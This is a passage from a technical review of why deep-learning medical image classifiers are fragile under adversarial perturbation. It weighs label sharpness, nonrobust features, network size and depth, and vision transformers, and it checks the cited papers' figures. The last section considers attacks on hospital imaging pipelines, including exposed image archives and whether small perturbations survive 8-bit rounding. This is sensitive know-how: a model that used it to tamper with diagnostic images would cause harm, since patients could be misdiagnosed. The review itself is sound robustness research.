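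A network can be fragile even without fine texture in its images. Mouton and colleagues shrank all their images to 32 by 32 pixels, so that one pixel of a chest X-ray covered about a centimetre of the patient, and their undefended networks still failed almost completely under attack. Fine texture did not contribute much to accuracy either. Konz and Mazurowski trained ResNet-18 on seven radiology datasets at sizes from 32 to 512 pixels per side and found that accuracy hardly fell at the small sizes. A direct test of the texture idea would be to smooth the texture in a set of scans, retrain the network and measure the robustness radii again.

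### Similar images with different labels

A small tumour changes the label of a breast MRI scan from healthy to cancer but leaves most of the image as it was. In ordinary photographs, two classes usually look quite different. Konz and Mazurowski turned this observation into a number, the label sharpness, which measures how similar two images in a dataset can be while having different labels:

K = maxⱼ,ₖ |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖₂

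Here xⱼ and xₖ are two images and yⱼ and yₖ are their labels, 0 or 1. The maximum covers all pairs in a random sample of 1,000 images, half from each class. Pairs with the same label contribute zero, so K is 1 divided by the L2 distance between the two closest images with different labels. For example, if those two images are 50 apart, K is 0.02.

The seven radiology datasets covered brain tumours, breast cancer and prostate cancer risk on MRI; bleeding on brain CT; and fluid around the lungs, bone and joint abnormalities and knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. The four natural-image datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Konz and Mazurowski made every task a choice between two classes. For each natural-image dataset, they drew the two classes at random and repeated the experiment with five different pairs. They resized all images to 224 by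 224 pixels, trained on between 500 and 1,750 images and tested on 750. They trained six networks on each dataset: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

This design removes several differences that spoil other comparisons between medical images and photographs, including the number of classes and the amount of training data, but not all of them. Three of the four natural datasets consist of enlarged thumbnails, and the medical tasks were harder. With 1,000 training images, for example, the networks had a loss of 0.40 to 0.98 on unaltered images from one pair of CIFAR-10 classes and 0.67 to 1.35 on the X-rays with fluid around the lungs.

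Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the radiology datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural-image datasets. It depends on the labels as well as the images. In the brain CT collection, it was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting one particular type.

Because K is a maximum, a single pair of images determines it. In the breast and brain MRI datasets, slices that show a tumour count as positive, and slices at least five away from any positive one count as negative. Two slices from the same patient can therefore look very similar but have opposite labels, which can't happen with photographs of cats and lorries. One wrongly labelled scan that closely resembles another would also raise K.

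### Checking the units

The reported label sharpness values are impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Konz and Mazurowski write that they do. A label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ would put the two closest images with different labels 4,000 apart, and 1 × 10⁻⁴ would put them 10,000 apart. But an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are only 224 apart in greyscale and 388 apart in colour.

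The values make sense if the pixels ran from 0 to 255. A distance of 4,000 between two greyscale images then means a typical difference of 18 grey levels per pixel, and 10,000 between two colour images means a typical difference of 26 levels per colour channel in each pixel. Sample code on Konz and Mazurowski's project page also hints at this. It loads CIFAR-10 photographs scaled from 0 to 1 and prints the label sharpness to three decimal places, so a value near 10⁻⁴ would appear as 0.000.

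The number of colour channels affects the comparison between datasets, though using the same wrong scale for all of them would not. Copying a greyscale image into three channels multiplies every distance by √3 and so divides the label sharpness, K, by √3. If the radiology images had one channel each, the conversion would lower their typical label sharpness from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Konz and Mazurowski describe their results after the conversion as similar, but by this arithmetic the gap between a typical radiology dataset and a typical colour-photograph dataset would shrink from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

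The distances also show that similar images with different labels don't by themselves make a network fail when pixels change by one grey level. A program could store the 1,000 sampled scans and give any new image the label of the nearest one. If the closest scans with different labels are 4,000 apart, an attacker would have to move a stored scan by at least 2,000 to change its label, which means changing at least some pixels by about 9 grey levels. The program would probably diagnose new patients badly, but its robustness radius on the stored scans would be at least nine times the one grey level that often defeats a deep network.

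### Does label sharpness predict the damage?

Konz and Mazurowski attacked all the networks with FGSM at budgets of 1/255 to 8/255, measured how much the average loss rose, and correlated the rise with label sharpness. A correlation of 1 means the two increase together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives the correlations over all eleven datasets and separately for the radiology and natural ones.

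| Network | All, 1/255 | Radiology, 1/255 | Natural, 1/255 | All, 8/255 | Radiology, 8/255 | Natural, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.39 | 0.54 | 0.31 | −0.58 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.37 | 0.18 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.39 | 0.34 | 0.04 | −0.48 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.55 | −0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.50 |
| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 0.69 | −0.38 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
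| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.57 | 0.49 | −0.66 |

Across all the datasets, higher label sharpness correlated with a larger rise in the loss for every network. Part of this correlation comes from the difference between radiology and natural-image datasets, since the radiology datasets had both higher label sharpness and larger rises. Any other property that separates radiology scans from natural images would produce a similar correlation.

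The correlations within each group avoid this problem but are less convincing. Among the radiology datasets, they were all positive at 1/255 but ranged from −0.23 to 0.66 at 8/255. Among the natural datasets, they were negative for every network at both budgets, so the loss rose less where label sharpness was higher.

The correlations also rest on very few datasets. If each dataset counts as one independent point, a correlation across eleven datasets must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. Three of the six networks exceed this at a perturbation size of 1/255, and none do at 8/255. For the seven radiology datasets, the threshold is about 0.75, and no network reaches it. The negative correlations across the four natural-image datasets could easily be due to chance too.

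Since the loss can rise without the label changing, a multi-step attack that estimated the radius of each image would give a better test.

Konz and Mazurowski also measured label sharpness in the ISIC skin-lesion images, where the task was to recognise moles. It was about 1 × 10⁻⁴, at the upper end of the natural datasets and below all seven radiology datasets. Some of the skin networks were between the natural-image and radiology networks in their vulnerability to attack, and others were close to the natural-image networks. This fits the finding that skin networks often withstand weak attacks better than retinal or chest networks. But low label sharpness does not protect a network against a strong attack. PGD at 1/255 almost completely defeated the melanoma network of Ma and colleagues, which was trained on images from the same archive but with different labels.

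The brain CT scans allow a cleaner test because the two bleeding tasks use the same collection but differ in label sharpness. Konz and Mazurowski trained all six networks on both tasks, and every network was more accurate on the task with lower label sharpness. However, they compared the networks only on unaltered scans. Attacking these networks would show whether changing the labels alone changes the robustness radius.

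### What the theorem proves

Konz and Mazurowski back up the correlation with a theorem about the average robustness radius. It starts from a known bound for a single image:

R ≥ M / (√2 · K_f)

Here M is the margin, and K_f is the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change per unit of L2 distance. A network with a smaller K_f needs a larger change to the image before its predicted label flips. Konz and Mazurowski argue that as the training set grows, K_f approaches the label sharpness K, because the network fits the labels of more images. Replacing K_f with K gives a lower bound, proportional to 1/K, on the average radius.

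The theorem gives only a lower bound on the radius, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the radius itself is smaller. If the bound falls from 1 grey level to 0.4, the true radius could still be 5 grey levels in both cases. The theorem is therefore consistent with medical networks being more fragile but doesn't imply that they are.

Replacing K_f with K causes a more serious problem. The bound requires the steepest rate over all possible images, including perturbed ones, but the argument that K_f approaches K covers only realistic images, and a footnote in the paper excludes adversarially perturbed ones. A network's output can change slowly between real images and very steeply elsewhere. In the two-number example of a tilted boundary, the classifier's output changes by 1 per unit of distance between real images, which suggests a radius of about 1, but the true radius is about 0.01.

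The reported values show how large the error can be. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a label sharpness of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and a margin of 1 (the largest possible difference between two probabilities) give an L2 distance of about 2,800. To move that far, a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels must change by more than 12 grey levels in at least some pixels. Even an average margin of 0.5 would guarantee an average radius of about 6 grey levels. Yet Konz and Mazurowski write that FGSM with a budget of 2 grey levels made their medical networks' predictions "completely unreliable". Their theorem requires a sufficiently large training set, and 1,750 images may not be enough, in which case its guarantee need not hold for the networks in the experiment.

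They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that label sharpness causes even the effect they studied most closely, the larger errors medical networks make on unaltered test images. The idea remains plausible, mainly because of the correlation across all eleven datasets, with little added support from the theorem.

### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Networks may also be fragile because they learn nonrobust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

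A pattern can be useful to a classifier and still be easy to reverse. Suppose scans of 224 by 224 pixels contain a fixed pattern of light and dark pixels. On diseased scans, the light pixels are half a grey level brighter than usual and the dark ones half a grey level darker. On healthy scans, the pattern is inverted. Every pixel also varies at random by about 20 grey levels, so no single pixel is useful and nobody could see the pattern. A network can average the differences from the usual grey level across all 50,176 pixels, flipping the sign for the dark ones. The average is 0.5 for diseased scans and −0.5 for healthy ones, while the random variation shrinks to 20/224, or about 0.09, so the network would almost never be wrong. But an attacker who moves each pixel by one grey level against the pattern turns 0.5 into −0.5 and reverses the diagnosis.

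In real scans, neighbouring pixels vary together, so the random variation wouldn't cancel as completely. Experiments are needed to determine whether medical images contain such patterns.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Mouton and colleagues looked for nonrobust features in five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They used a procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had designed for natural images in 2019:

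1. Train a network on the original training images. Mouton and colleagues used WRN-16-8, a 16-layer residual network with wide layers, and no pretraining.
2. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, choose a target class at random.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 until the network assigns the image to the target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its new label.
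5. Train a second network from scratch on these altered images only.
6. Test the second network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with random labels. An X-ray of clear lungs might be labeled "pneumonia". Visible signs of disease no longer predict the label, so a network that learned only from them would do no better than chance on the test. Only the perturbation in each image consistently matches its new label.

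The second networks did much better than chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of nine tissue classes, the second network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

So the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images and help to predict the diagnosis. If the first network had been sensitive only to meaningless directions left over from training, the second network would have learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Some of the first network's sensitivity may still be to meaningless directions, since the experiment shows only that part of it is to useful patterns.

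Visible signs don't explain the 81.62% score in the two-class result, whether or not the random targets could include the original class. If they could, about half of the X-rays kept their correct label, and visible signs were uninformative. If they couldn't, every label was wrong, and a network that relied on visible signs would have scored below 50%.

It is less certain that all of these patterns are invisible to people. A change of four grey levels could include a very faint copy of a familiar sign, such as a slightly cloudier lung, and the second network might have learned the sign from that copy. The procedure counts anything that PGD can reverse within the budget as nonrobust, even if a radiologist would recognise it at higher contrast.

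### What happens without the fragile patterns?

To measure how much accuracy depends on nonrobust features, Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, using images perturbed with a budget of 4/255. This training discourages a network from using patterns that an attack can reverse. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the normally trained networks and those trained only on nonrobust features kept a balanced accuracy of 0.04% or less. The table shows the results for the adversarially trained networks, in percent.

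| Dataset | Images | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | tissue slides | 76.08 | 57.45 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| OctMNIST | retinal scans | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| OrganSMNIST | abdominal CT | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| BreastMNIST | ultrasound | 74.75 | 64.79 |

Classifiers trained on the same images can therefore withstand changes of four grey levels on most of the images they classify correctly. Their balanced accuracy on unaltered images was 2 to 12 percentage points lower than with normal training. The normally trained network reached 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST. Ordinary training doesn't give up this accuracy for robustness, because it rewards accuracy on the training images and doesn't penalise fragility.

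On PneumoniaMNIST, the network that had learned only nonrobust features scored 81.62%, compared with 83.68% for the adversarially trained network. For this task, nonrobust features alone were almost as informative as robust ones.

Networks that used nonrobust features also did badly on images with ordinary defects. Mouton and colleagues tested all their networks on copies of the test sets damaged by contrast changes, noise, blur, JPEG compression and other defects. The balanced accuracy of the normally trained network fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the adversarially trained networks reached 45.78% and 60.90%. PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset on which the adversarially trained network didn't do best. These results suggest that ordinary damage, like a deliberate attack, can easily destroy faint patterns. But Mouton and colleagues note that training the normal networks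 on damaged images might have narrowed the gap, and that they did not test images from a new source, such as another hospital.

Repeating the experiment with a budget of 8/255 gave broadly the same results on unaltered images. The small image size is a larger limitation, because a budget of 4/255 at 32 by 32 pixels allows a smaller total change by the L2 norm than 1/255 does at 224 by 224. Larger scans could contain more nonrobust features, or different ones, and these results can't show how many. The networks also all had the same design.

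### How the explanations fit together

Label sharpness could help explain why networks rely on nonrobust features. When two classes look very similar, obvious patterns distinguish fewer cases, so training benefits more from faint ones, some of which could come from texture. If this account is right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy more on datasets with high label sharpness, because it stops the network from using patterns that contribute more to accuracy on those datasets. Konz and Mazurowski measured one side of this relationship and Mouton and colleagues measured the other, but on different datasets.

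Label sharpness can't fully explain the fragility, because it compares raw pixels and misses patterns hidden in the variation between patients. In the invented example with the half-grey-level pattern, random variation puts any two scans about 6,300 apart, so label sharpness is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. That is well below the typical value for radiology datasets, yet a network that relied on the pattern would fail at a change of less than one grey level.

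Of the three explanations, nonrobust features have the best support. Mouton and colleagues changed what the networks could learn from and measured the effect on five kinds of medical image. The evidence for label sharpness is only a correlation across eleven datasets, and the evidence for texture is a handful of saliency maps. Nonrobust features explain why medical classifiers are fragile, but not why they might be more fragile than classifiers of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues had already found nonrobust features in photographs, and Mouton and colleagues did not compare photographs with medical images. Running the relabelling experiment on both, with the same network, image size and number of classes, would show whether medical classifiers depend more on nonrobust features.

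## Does the choice of network make classifiers fragile?

Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility mainly to the networks. Engineers designed ResNet-50 and similar networks to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and medical researchers reuse them for tasks with only a few classes. A network with far more weights than its task needs can fit the training images in many ways, and ordinary training does not favour the one with the smallest slopes. Ma and colleagues call such networks overparameterised and argue that they produce a sharp loss surface.

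### Are the networks larger than the tasks need?

The networks commonly used to classify medical images are almost certainly larger than they need to be. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared ResNet-50 with a family of simpler networks on retinal photographs. ResNet-50, with 23,570,408 weights, reached an AUC of 96.4%, while the smallest of the simple networks, with 1,076,480 weights, reached 95.8%. The gap was much wider on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 had the correct label among its top five answers for 92% of photographs, compared with 73.5% for the small network. When trained from random weights on only 5,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than a network about a third of its size (92.2% against 93.6%).

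The surplus of weights is also larger in medicine, measured simply as weights per training image. ResNet-50 has about 24 weights for each of ImageNet's roughly one million training images. Ma and colleagues trained the same design on 18,438 photographs of skin lesions, which gave it about 1,280 weights per image.

Raghu and colleagues measured accuracy, though, and not how easily the networks fail under attack. An oversized network could still be a robust one.

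### How Ma and colleagues plotted the loss

To connect size with fragility, Ma and colleagues first looked at the output of an intermediate layer of ResNet-50. Photographs produced complex shapes there and medical images produced simple ones, which they took as a sign that the medical tasks don't require a complex network. They then drew the loss surface around single images by moving each image in two directions at once:

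x′ = x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

One direction of perturbation, g, is the sign of the gradient from the network under attack. The other, g⊥, is an adversarial direction from separately trained networks. The loss was plotted as a height while the step sizes along these directions, ε₁ and ε₂, increased from 0 to 8/255. It rose extremely steeply around the medical images but looked flat around the photographs.

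All the medical networks in the study were ResNet-50s, so the plots can't show the effect of using a smaller network. The medical and photograph networks also differed in their training data and number of classes, and either difference could have changed the shape of the loss surface. The height of the loss is also a poor guide to the robustness radius, and a network can be vulnerable even if its surface looks flat in such a plot. FGSM makes ImageNet networks misclassify most photographs at 2/255, well within the plotted range.

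Ma and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues for the idea that using an overly complex network on a simple task usually causes a sharp loss landscape. But that paper is better known for finding the opposite, that networks with more capacity were more robust.

The hypothesis also fits poorly with the results of Joel and colleagues, who used the same network design for cancer scans, CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. The network was most oversized for the digits, which were the easiest task, yet they were by far the hardest images to attack. Their strong contrast may explain this, but an oversized network on an easy task is evidently not always fragile.

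### Five networks under the same attacks

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) compared ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT, from the family that Raghu and colleagues designed. The tasks were to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, and four conditions of the retina in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They trained each network ten times per task, starting from random weights and using a new random split of the images each time.

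They attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, targeting the network's least likely label. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The paper's budgets are plain numbers (1, 0.1 and 2), which must be grey levels, because the pixels ran from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1 on that scale would cover the whole range.

| Images and budget | Attack | Five-layer | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
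|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, 1/255 | None | 96.43 | 97.43 | 97.46 | 97.41 | 96.90 |
| | FGSM | 88.83 | 24.63 | 15.13 | 5.77 | 9.37 |
| | PGD | 88.37 | 15.07 | 7.10 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Skin, 0.1/255 | None | 96.40 | 95.53 | 95.03 | 95.07 | 95.20 |
| | FGSM | 92.80 | 66.30 | 49.37 | 53.23 | 49.10 |
| | PGD | 92.63 | 53.30 | 38.17 | 41.83 | 43.63 |
| OCT, 2/255 | None | 96.30 | 95.53 | 95.03 | 95.07 | 95.20 |
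| | FGSM | 88.58 | 63.85 | 63.00 | 67.88 | 68.65 |
| | PGD | 78.35 | 55.85 | 35.23 | 37.98 | 36.13 |

The five-layer network was far more robust than the others, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. On chest X-rays, PGD reversed nearly all of ResNet-50's correct predictions but less than a tenth of the five-layer network's. ResNet-50 failed here without ImageNet pretraining, so the fragility doesn't require pretraining.

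Rodriguez and colleagues tested budgets from 0.01 to 10 grey levels and chose, for each kind of image, the one with the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so these budgets show the effect at its largest. The clean accuracies of the four ResNets are the same on skin images as on OCT images to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error in one of the two sets. This doesn't affect the comparison much, because the gaps under attack are so large.

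Among the ResNets, the pattern is weaker than the paper suggests. ResNet-8 did better than the deeper ones under PGD on all three tasks. But on the skin and OCT tasks, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20, and the differences among the three deeper networks were small compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 8 to 16 percentage points). ResNet-50 was the most robust of the four under FGSM on OCT scans.

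### Fewer layers, but perhaps more weights

Rodriguez and colleagues call the five-layer network the least complex of the five and advise hospitals without expertise in defences to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. That is true of its depth but possibly not of its number of weights. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and its number of weights is

weights = (filter width)² × channels in × filters

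The five-layer network uses filters of 7 by 7 pixels, with 32 in the first layer and the number doubling in each layer to reach 512 in the fifth.

| Layer | Channels in | Filters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 32 | 4,704 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 100,352 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 401,408 |
| 4 | 128 | 256 | 1,605,632 |
| 5 | 256 | 512 | 6,422,528 |

The total is about 8.5 million, which agrees with the 8,532,480 that Raghu and colleagues report. That is roughly a third of ResNet-50.

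Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how many weights their smaller ResNets have. The original ResNets with 20 and 32 layers, designed for CIFAR-10, use filters of 3 by 3 pixels and at most 64 filters per layer. Each layer therefore has at most 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, and even 32 such layers have fewer than 1.2 million. If Rodriguez and colleagues used that design, their most robust network had at least seven times as many weights as ResNet-8, ResNet-20 or ResNet-32, so the number of weights would not explain the biggest gap in the table.

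Several other differences could explain it. Each layer can amplify a small change, and the five-layer network has fewer layers. It also has no shortcuts between them. Its filters cover 49 pixels at a time instead of 9, and it applies max pooling after every layer, which keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 window.

Max pooling can make a network more robust, but it can also give an attack a misleading gradient. Suppose the two largest values in a window are 5.0 and 4.9, and an attack lowers the first to 4.8. Based on the gradient, the output should fall by 0.2, but it falls by only 0.1 because 4.9 is now the largest value. PGD can adjust at its next step by starting to lower the second value, but FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

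On chest X-rays, 20 steps of PGD did hardly any better against the five-layer network than the single step of FGSM (88.37% against 88.83%). This would be expected if the slopes barely change within one grey level, in which case the robustness is real. It would also happen if the gradients were useless and both attacks failed to make progress. Very confident answers are less likely than usual to make the gradients useless here, because these attacks lower the loss for the wrong class, and that loss keeps a large slope however confident the network is. That slope could still vanish if the software rounded the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Running Square Attack on the five-layer network would help to distinguish real robustness from useless gradients.

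The OCT scans have four classes, and making a network choose the least likely label is harder than just making it choose a wrong label. An untargeted attack might therefore have done more damage to all five networks, perhaps more to some than to others.

### Do the pictures explain the gap?

To explain their results, Rodriguez and colleagues drew saliency maps of the five-layer network and ResNet-50. The five-layer network was most sensitive to the relevant anatomy, while ResNet-50's sensitivity was scattered over areas that don't contribute to the diagnosis. They conclude that ResNet-50 relies more on nonrobust features.

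The focus of a saliency map doesn't reliably indicate robustness, even among maps from the same paper. The captions to its maps of adversarially trained networks describe ResNet-50's sensitivity as concentrated and ResNet-8's as scattered, yet ResNet-8 was the more robust of the two on chest X-rays and skin lesions.

They also tried to draw the class boundaries. They took the outputs of each network's last layer, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, and coloured the plane by the class of the nearest points. ResNet-50's boundary was more tangled, and its images lay closer to it. But t-SNE is designed to keep similar points together, not to preserve distances, so a short distance on the plot need not mean a small robustness radius. After adversarial training, the boundaries looked more complicated on all three tasks, although the networks had become much more robust.

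### The order changes after adversarial training

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the four ResNets, but not the five-layer network, on perturbed images. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and after a PGD attack at the budget shown.

| Network | Chest, clean | Chest, 10/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 1/255 | OCT, clean | OCT, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01 | 82.14 | 88.14 | 82.37 | 78.12 | 47.28 |
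| ResNet-20 | 88.27 | 74.05 | 89.56 | 74.49 | 71.01 | 62.56 |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92 | 72.96 | 88.02 | 80.01 | 62.77 | 57.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90 | 61.11 | 89.64 | 74.92 | 88.67 | 67.95 |

Under attack, ResNet-8 did best on chest X-rays and skin lesions, but on OCT scans ResNet-50 did best and ResNet-8 did worst. Part of ResNet-50's lead on OCT comes from its higher clean accuracy. But ResNet-8 also kept the smallest share of its own clean accuracy on OCT, about 61%, compared with 77% for ResNet-50 and 91% for ResNet-32.

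The chest results for ResNet-50 matter more for Ma and colleagues' hypothesis. After ordinary training, its accuracy fell to 0.83% when pixels changed by at most one grey level, but after adversarial training the same architecture, with the same number of weights, kept 61.11% accuracy at ten grey levels. A large number of weights therefore doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. At most, it affects which of the many possible solutions ordinary training finds.

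### Larger networks are often more robust on photographs

Studies of ordinary images usually find that networks with more weights are more robust. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small undefended networks with about 10,000 to 1,000,000 weights on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. Robustness rose with the number of weights and then levelled off, and some of the larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The main plots overstate the link because they average clean accuracy with accuracy under attack, and larger networks tend to be more accurate on clean images. When Borji divided the results by clean accuracy, the link weakened but didn't disappear.

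Gupta and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They built three kinds of undefended network, two for handwritten digits and a ResNet for CIFAR-10, each in ten sizes that differed in the width of the layers but not in their number. At the same L2 budget, the widest networks made far fewer errors than the narrowest under both PGD and AutoAttack, and software that checks for failed attacks flagged none. They scored total errors, so some of the advantage again comes from better clean accuracy, but they report that robustness kept improving with width after clean accuracy had stopped improving.

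A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke points to network size as a reason classifiers are fragile. As Borji describes it, a network needs far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. In a smooth fit, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For ImageNet, the theorem suggests this takes about 10 billion weights, over 400 times as many as ResNet-50 has. The theorem implies that a robust network must be large, but not that ordinary training will make a large network robust.

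The results on photographs and medical images seem to contradict each other, but a difference between the two kinds of image may not be the reason. In Rodriguez's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, the simpler networks were also more robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, in versions with two, four and ten classes. On handwritten digits, the choice of network made almost no difference with two or ten classes.

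A more likely explanation is that the experiments changed different things. Gupta and colleagues made layers wider, while Rodriguez and colleagues added layers and, in the most striking comparison, switched to another design. The five-layer network is shallow but wide, with up to 512 filters in a layer. If width makes networks less fragile and depth makes them more fragile, both sets of results make sense. Gupta and colleagues also list a theoretical paper by Zhu and others whose title describes width as good and depth as bad, though its analysis covers only two-layer networks.

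The simple networks of Raghu and colleagues would be good for testing whether network design affects fragility on medical images. They range from about 1.1 to 8.5 million weights and have nearly the same accuracy on retinal photographs, so differences in clean accuracy would hardly affect the comparison. Someone would have to attack them all in the same way, then change the width, depth and filter size one at a time.

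### Are vision transformers harder to attack?

ResNets and the five-layer network are all convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly combines information from all the patches.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared how well a vision transformer and ResNet-50 sorted kidney cancer slides into three subtypes. They trained both networks on slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. Before any attack, both had an AUC of about 0.96. A PGD attack with ε = 0.0015 (about 0.4 grey levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1) lowered the AUC to 0.429 for ResNet-50 but only to 0.827 for the transformer. On stomach cancer, the same ε lowered ResNet-50's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, and the transformer was again significantly more robust.

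They also attacked 450 small image tiles from the kidney slides and added a third network, BiT, a ResNet with more weights than ResNet-50 and pretrained on more images. This tested whether model size or the amount of pretraining data could explain the transformer's advantage. The table gives PGD's success rate in percent.

| ε | Grey levels | ResNet-50 | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 14.44 | 16.22 | 2.22 |
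| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 34.67 | 33.78 | 7.33 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 50.22 | 45.56 | 14.44 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 64.00 | 63.33 | 60.89 |

PGD succeeded on 14.44% of tiles (65 of 450) at ε = 0.00025 on ResNet-50, and reached the same rate on the transformer at ε = 0.0015. By this measure, the transformer tolerated changes about six times as large. This advantage is substantial but much smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

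BiT was no more robust than ResNet-50 overall, so more weights and more pretraining images don't seem to explain the transformer's lead. Results were mixed on whether BiT was easier to attack than ResNet-50. AutoAttack succeeded more often on BiT at all three small budgets (56.89% against 48.67% at ε = 0.0015), but PGD succeeded less often on BiT at two of them, and Square Attack did so at all three. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues nevertheless write that BiT was even easier to attack, and they take this as support for Ma and colleagues' view of large networks. But the transformer, which also has a large number of weights, was the most robust of the three networks.

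At ε = 0.1, a change of 25 grey levels, an attack should defeat nearly any undefended network, but none succeeded on more than about 64% of tiles. The success rates all correspond to whole numbers of tiles out of 450, so the total appears to include tiles that the network had misclassified before the attack. If the networks were right on only about 64% of single tiles, PGD may have reversed every correct prediction. Even then, AutoAttack should have done at least about as well as PGD, since it includes two versions of it, but it reached only 54.89% on ResNet-50. Some of the attacks probably didn't work properly, so the size of the transformer's advantage is uncertain.

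Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller than ResNet-50's and that its last layers separated the cancer subtypes more clearly. Both findings are consistent with the transformer's greater robustness, though the comparison of gradients would have been more informative if they had divided each gradient by the margin.

Adversarial training removed most of the difference. On kidney cancer at ε = 0.0015, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was slightly ahead of the adversarially trained transformer, with an AUC of 0.932 against 0.906. On stomach cancer, the transformer kept a small lead, with 0.657 against 0.595.

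### Foundation models

Developers now train foundation models, large networks that learn from broad collections of data and that others adapt to many tasks. Several of the medical ones are vision-language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues name two obstacles to using such models in clinics, their vulnerability to adversarial attacks and the computation they require.

BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model that reads images with a vision transformer, fell to nearly 0% average accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, a change of one grey level. Its transformer and large pretraining collection were not enough to protect it. This doesn't contradict the results on tissue slides, because Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested nothing between 0.4 and 25 grey levels. If the success rate of attacks on their transformer kept rising as it did at the smaller budgets, that model too would have lost many of its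 correct predictions at one grey level.

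## Could such an attack work on an imaging system in use?

In most experiments so far, the attacker knew the network's parameters and could feed altered numbers directly into its first layer. An outsider would rarely have either advantage. In a hospital, a scan goes from the scanner to an archive and then to the software that classifies it. An attacker has to change the image somewhere along that route, and the change has to survive the remaining steps.

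Medical images are sometimes easy to access. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million of them on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. But replacing an image in a working archive is harder than copying one, and researchers who test adversarial perturbations assume that the attacker can do it.

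### Rounding and bit depth

An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 100.3, saving the image rounds the value back to 100. When no pixel changes by as much as half a grey level (0.5/255), the saved file is identical to the original. Saving to such a file would therefore erase the attacks of Ma and colleagues on chest X-rays at 0.3/255, and those of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues at their three smallest perturbation limits, which were all below half a grey level.

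Even the 1/255 attacks of Ma and colleagues might not work once pixel values are rounded to whole grey levels. If their perturbation limits apply to pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a change of 1/255 is exactly half a grey level, and rounding would remove any smaller change.

Rounding weakens an attack much less when the perturbation exceeds half a grey level. FGSM with a budget of one grey level moves pixels by exactly one level, so there is nothing to round. PGD can produce fractional changes, but rounding pushes some values up and others down, and the errors nearly cancel if they are random. In the illustrative network with a margin of 5 and slopes of 0.01, these errors would typically move the margin by only about 0.004.

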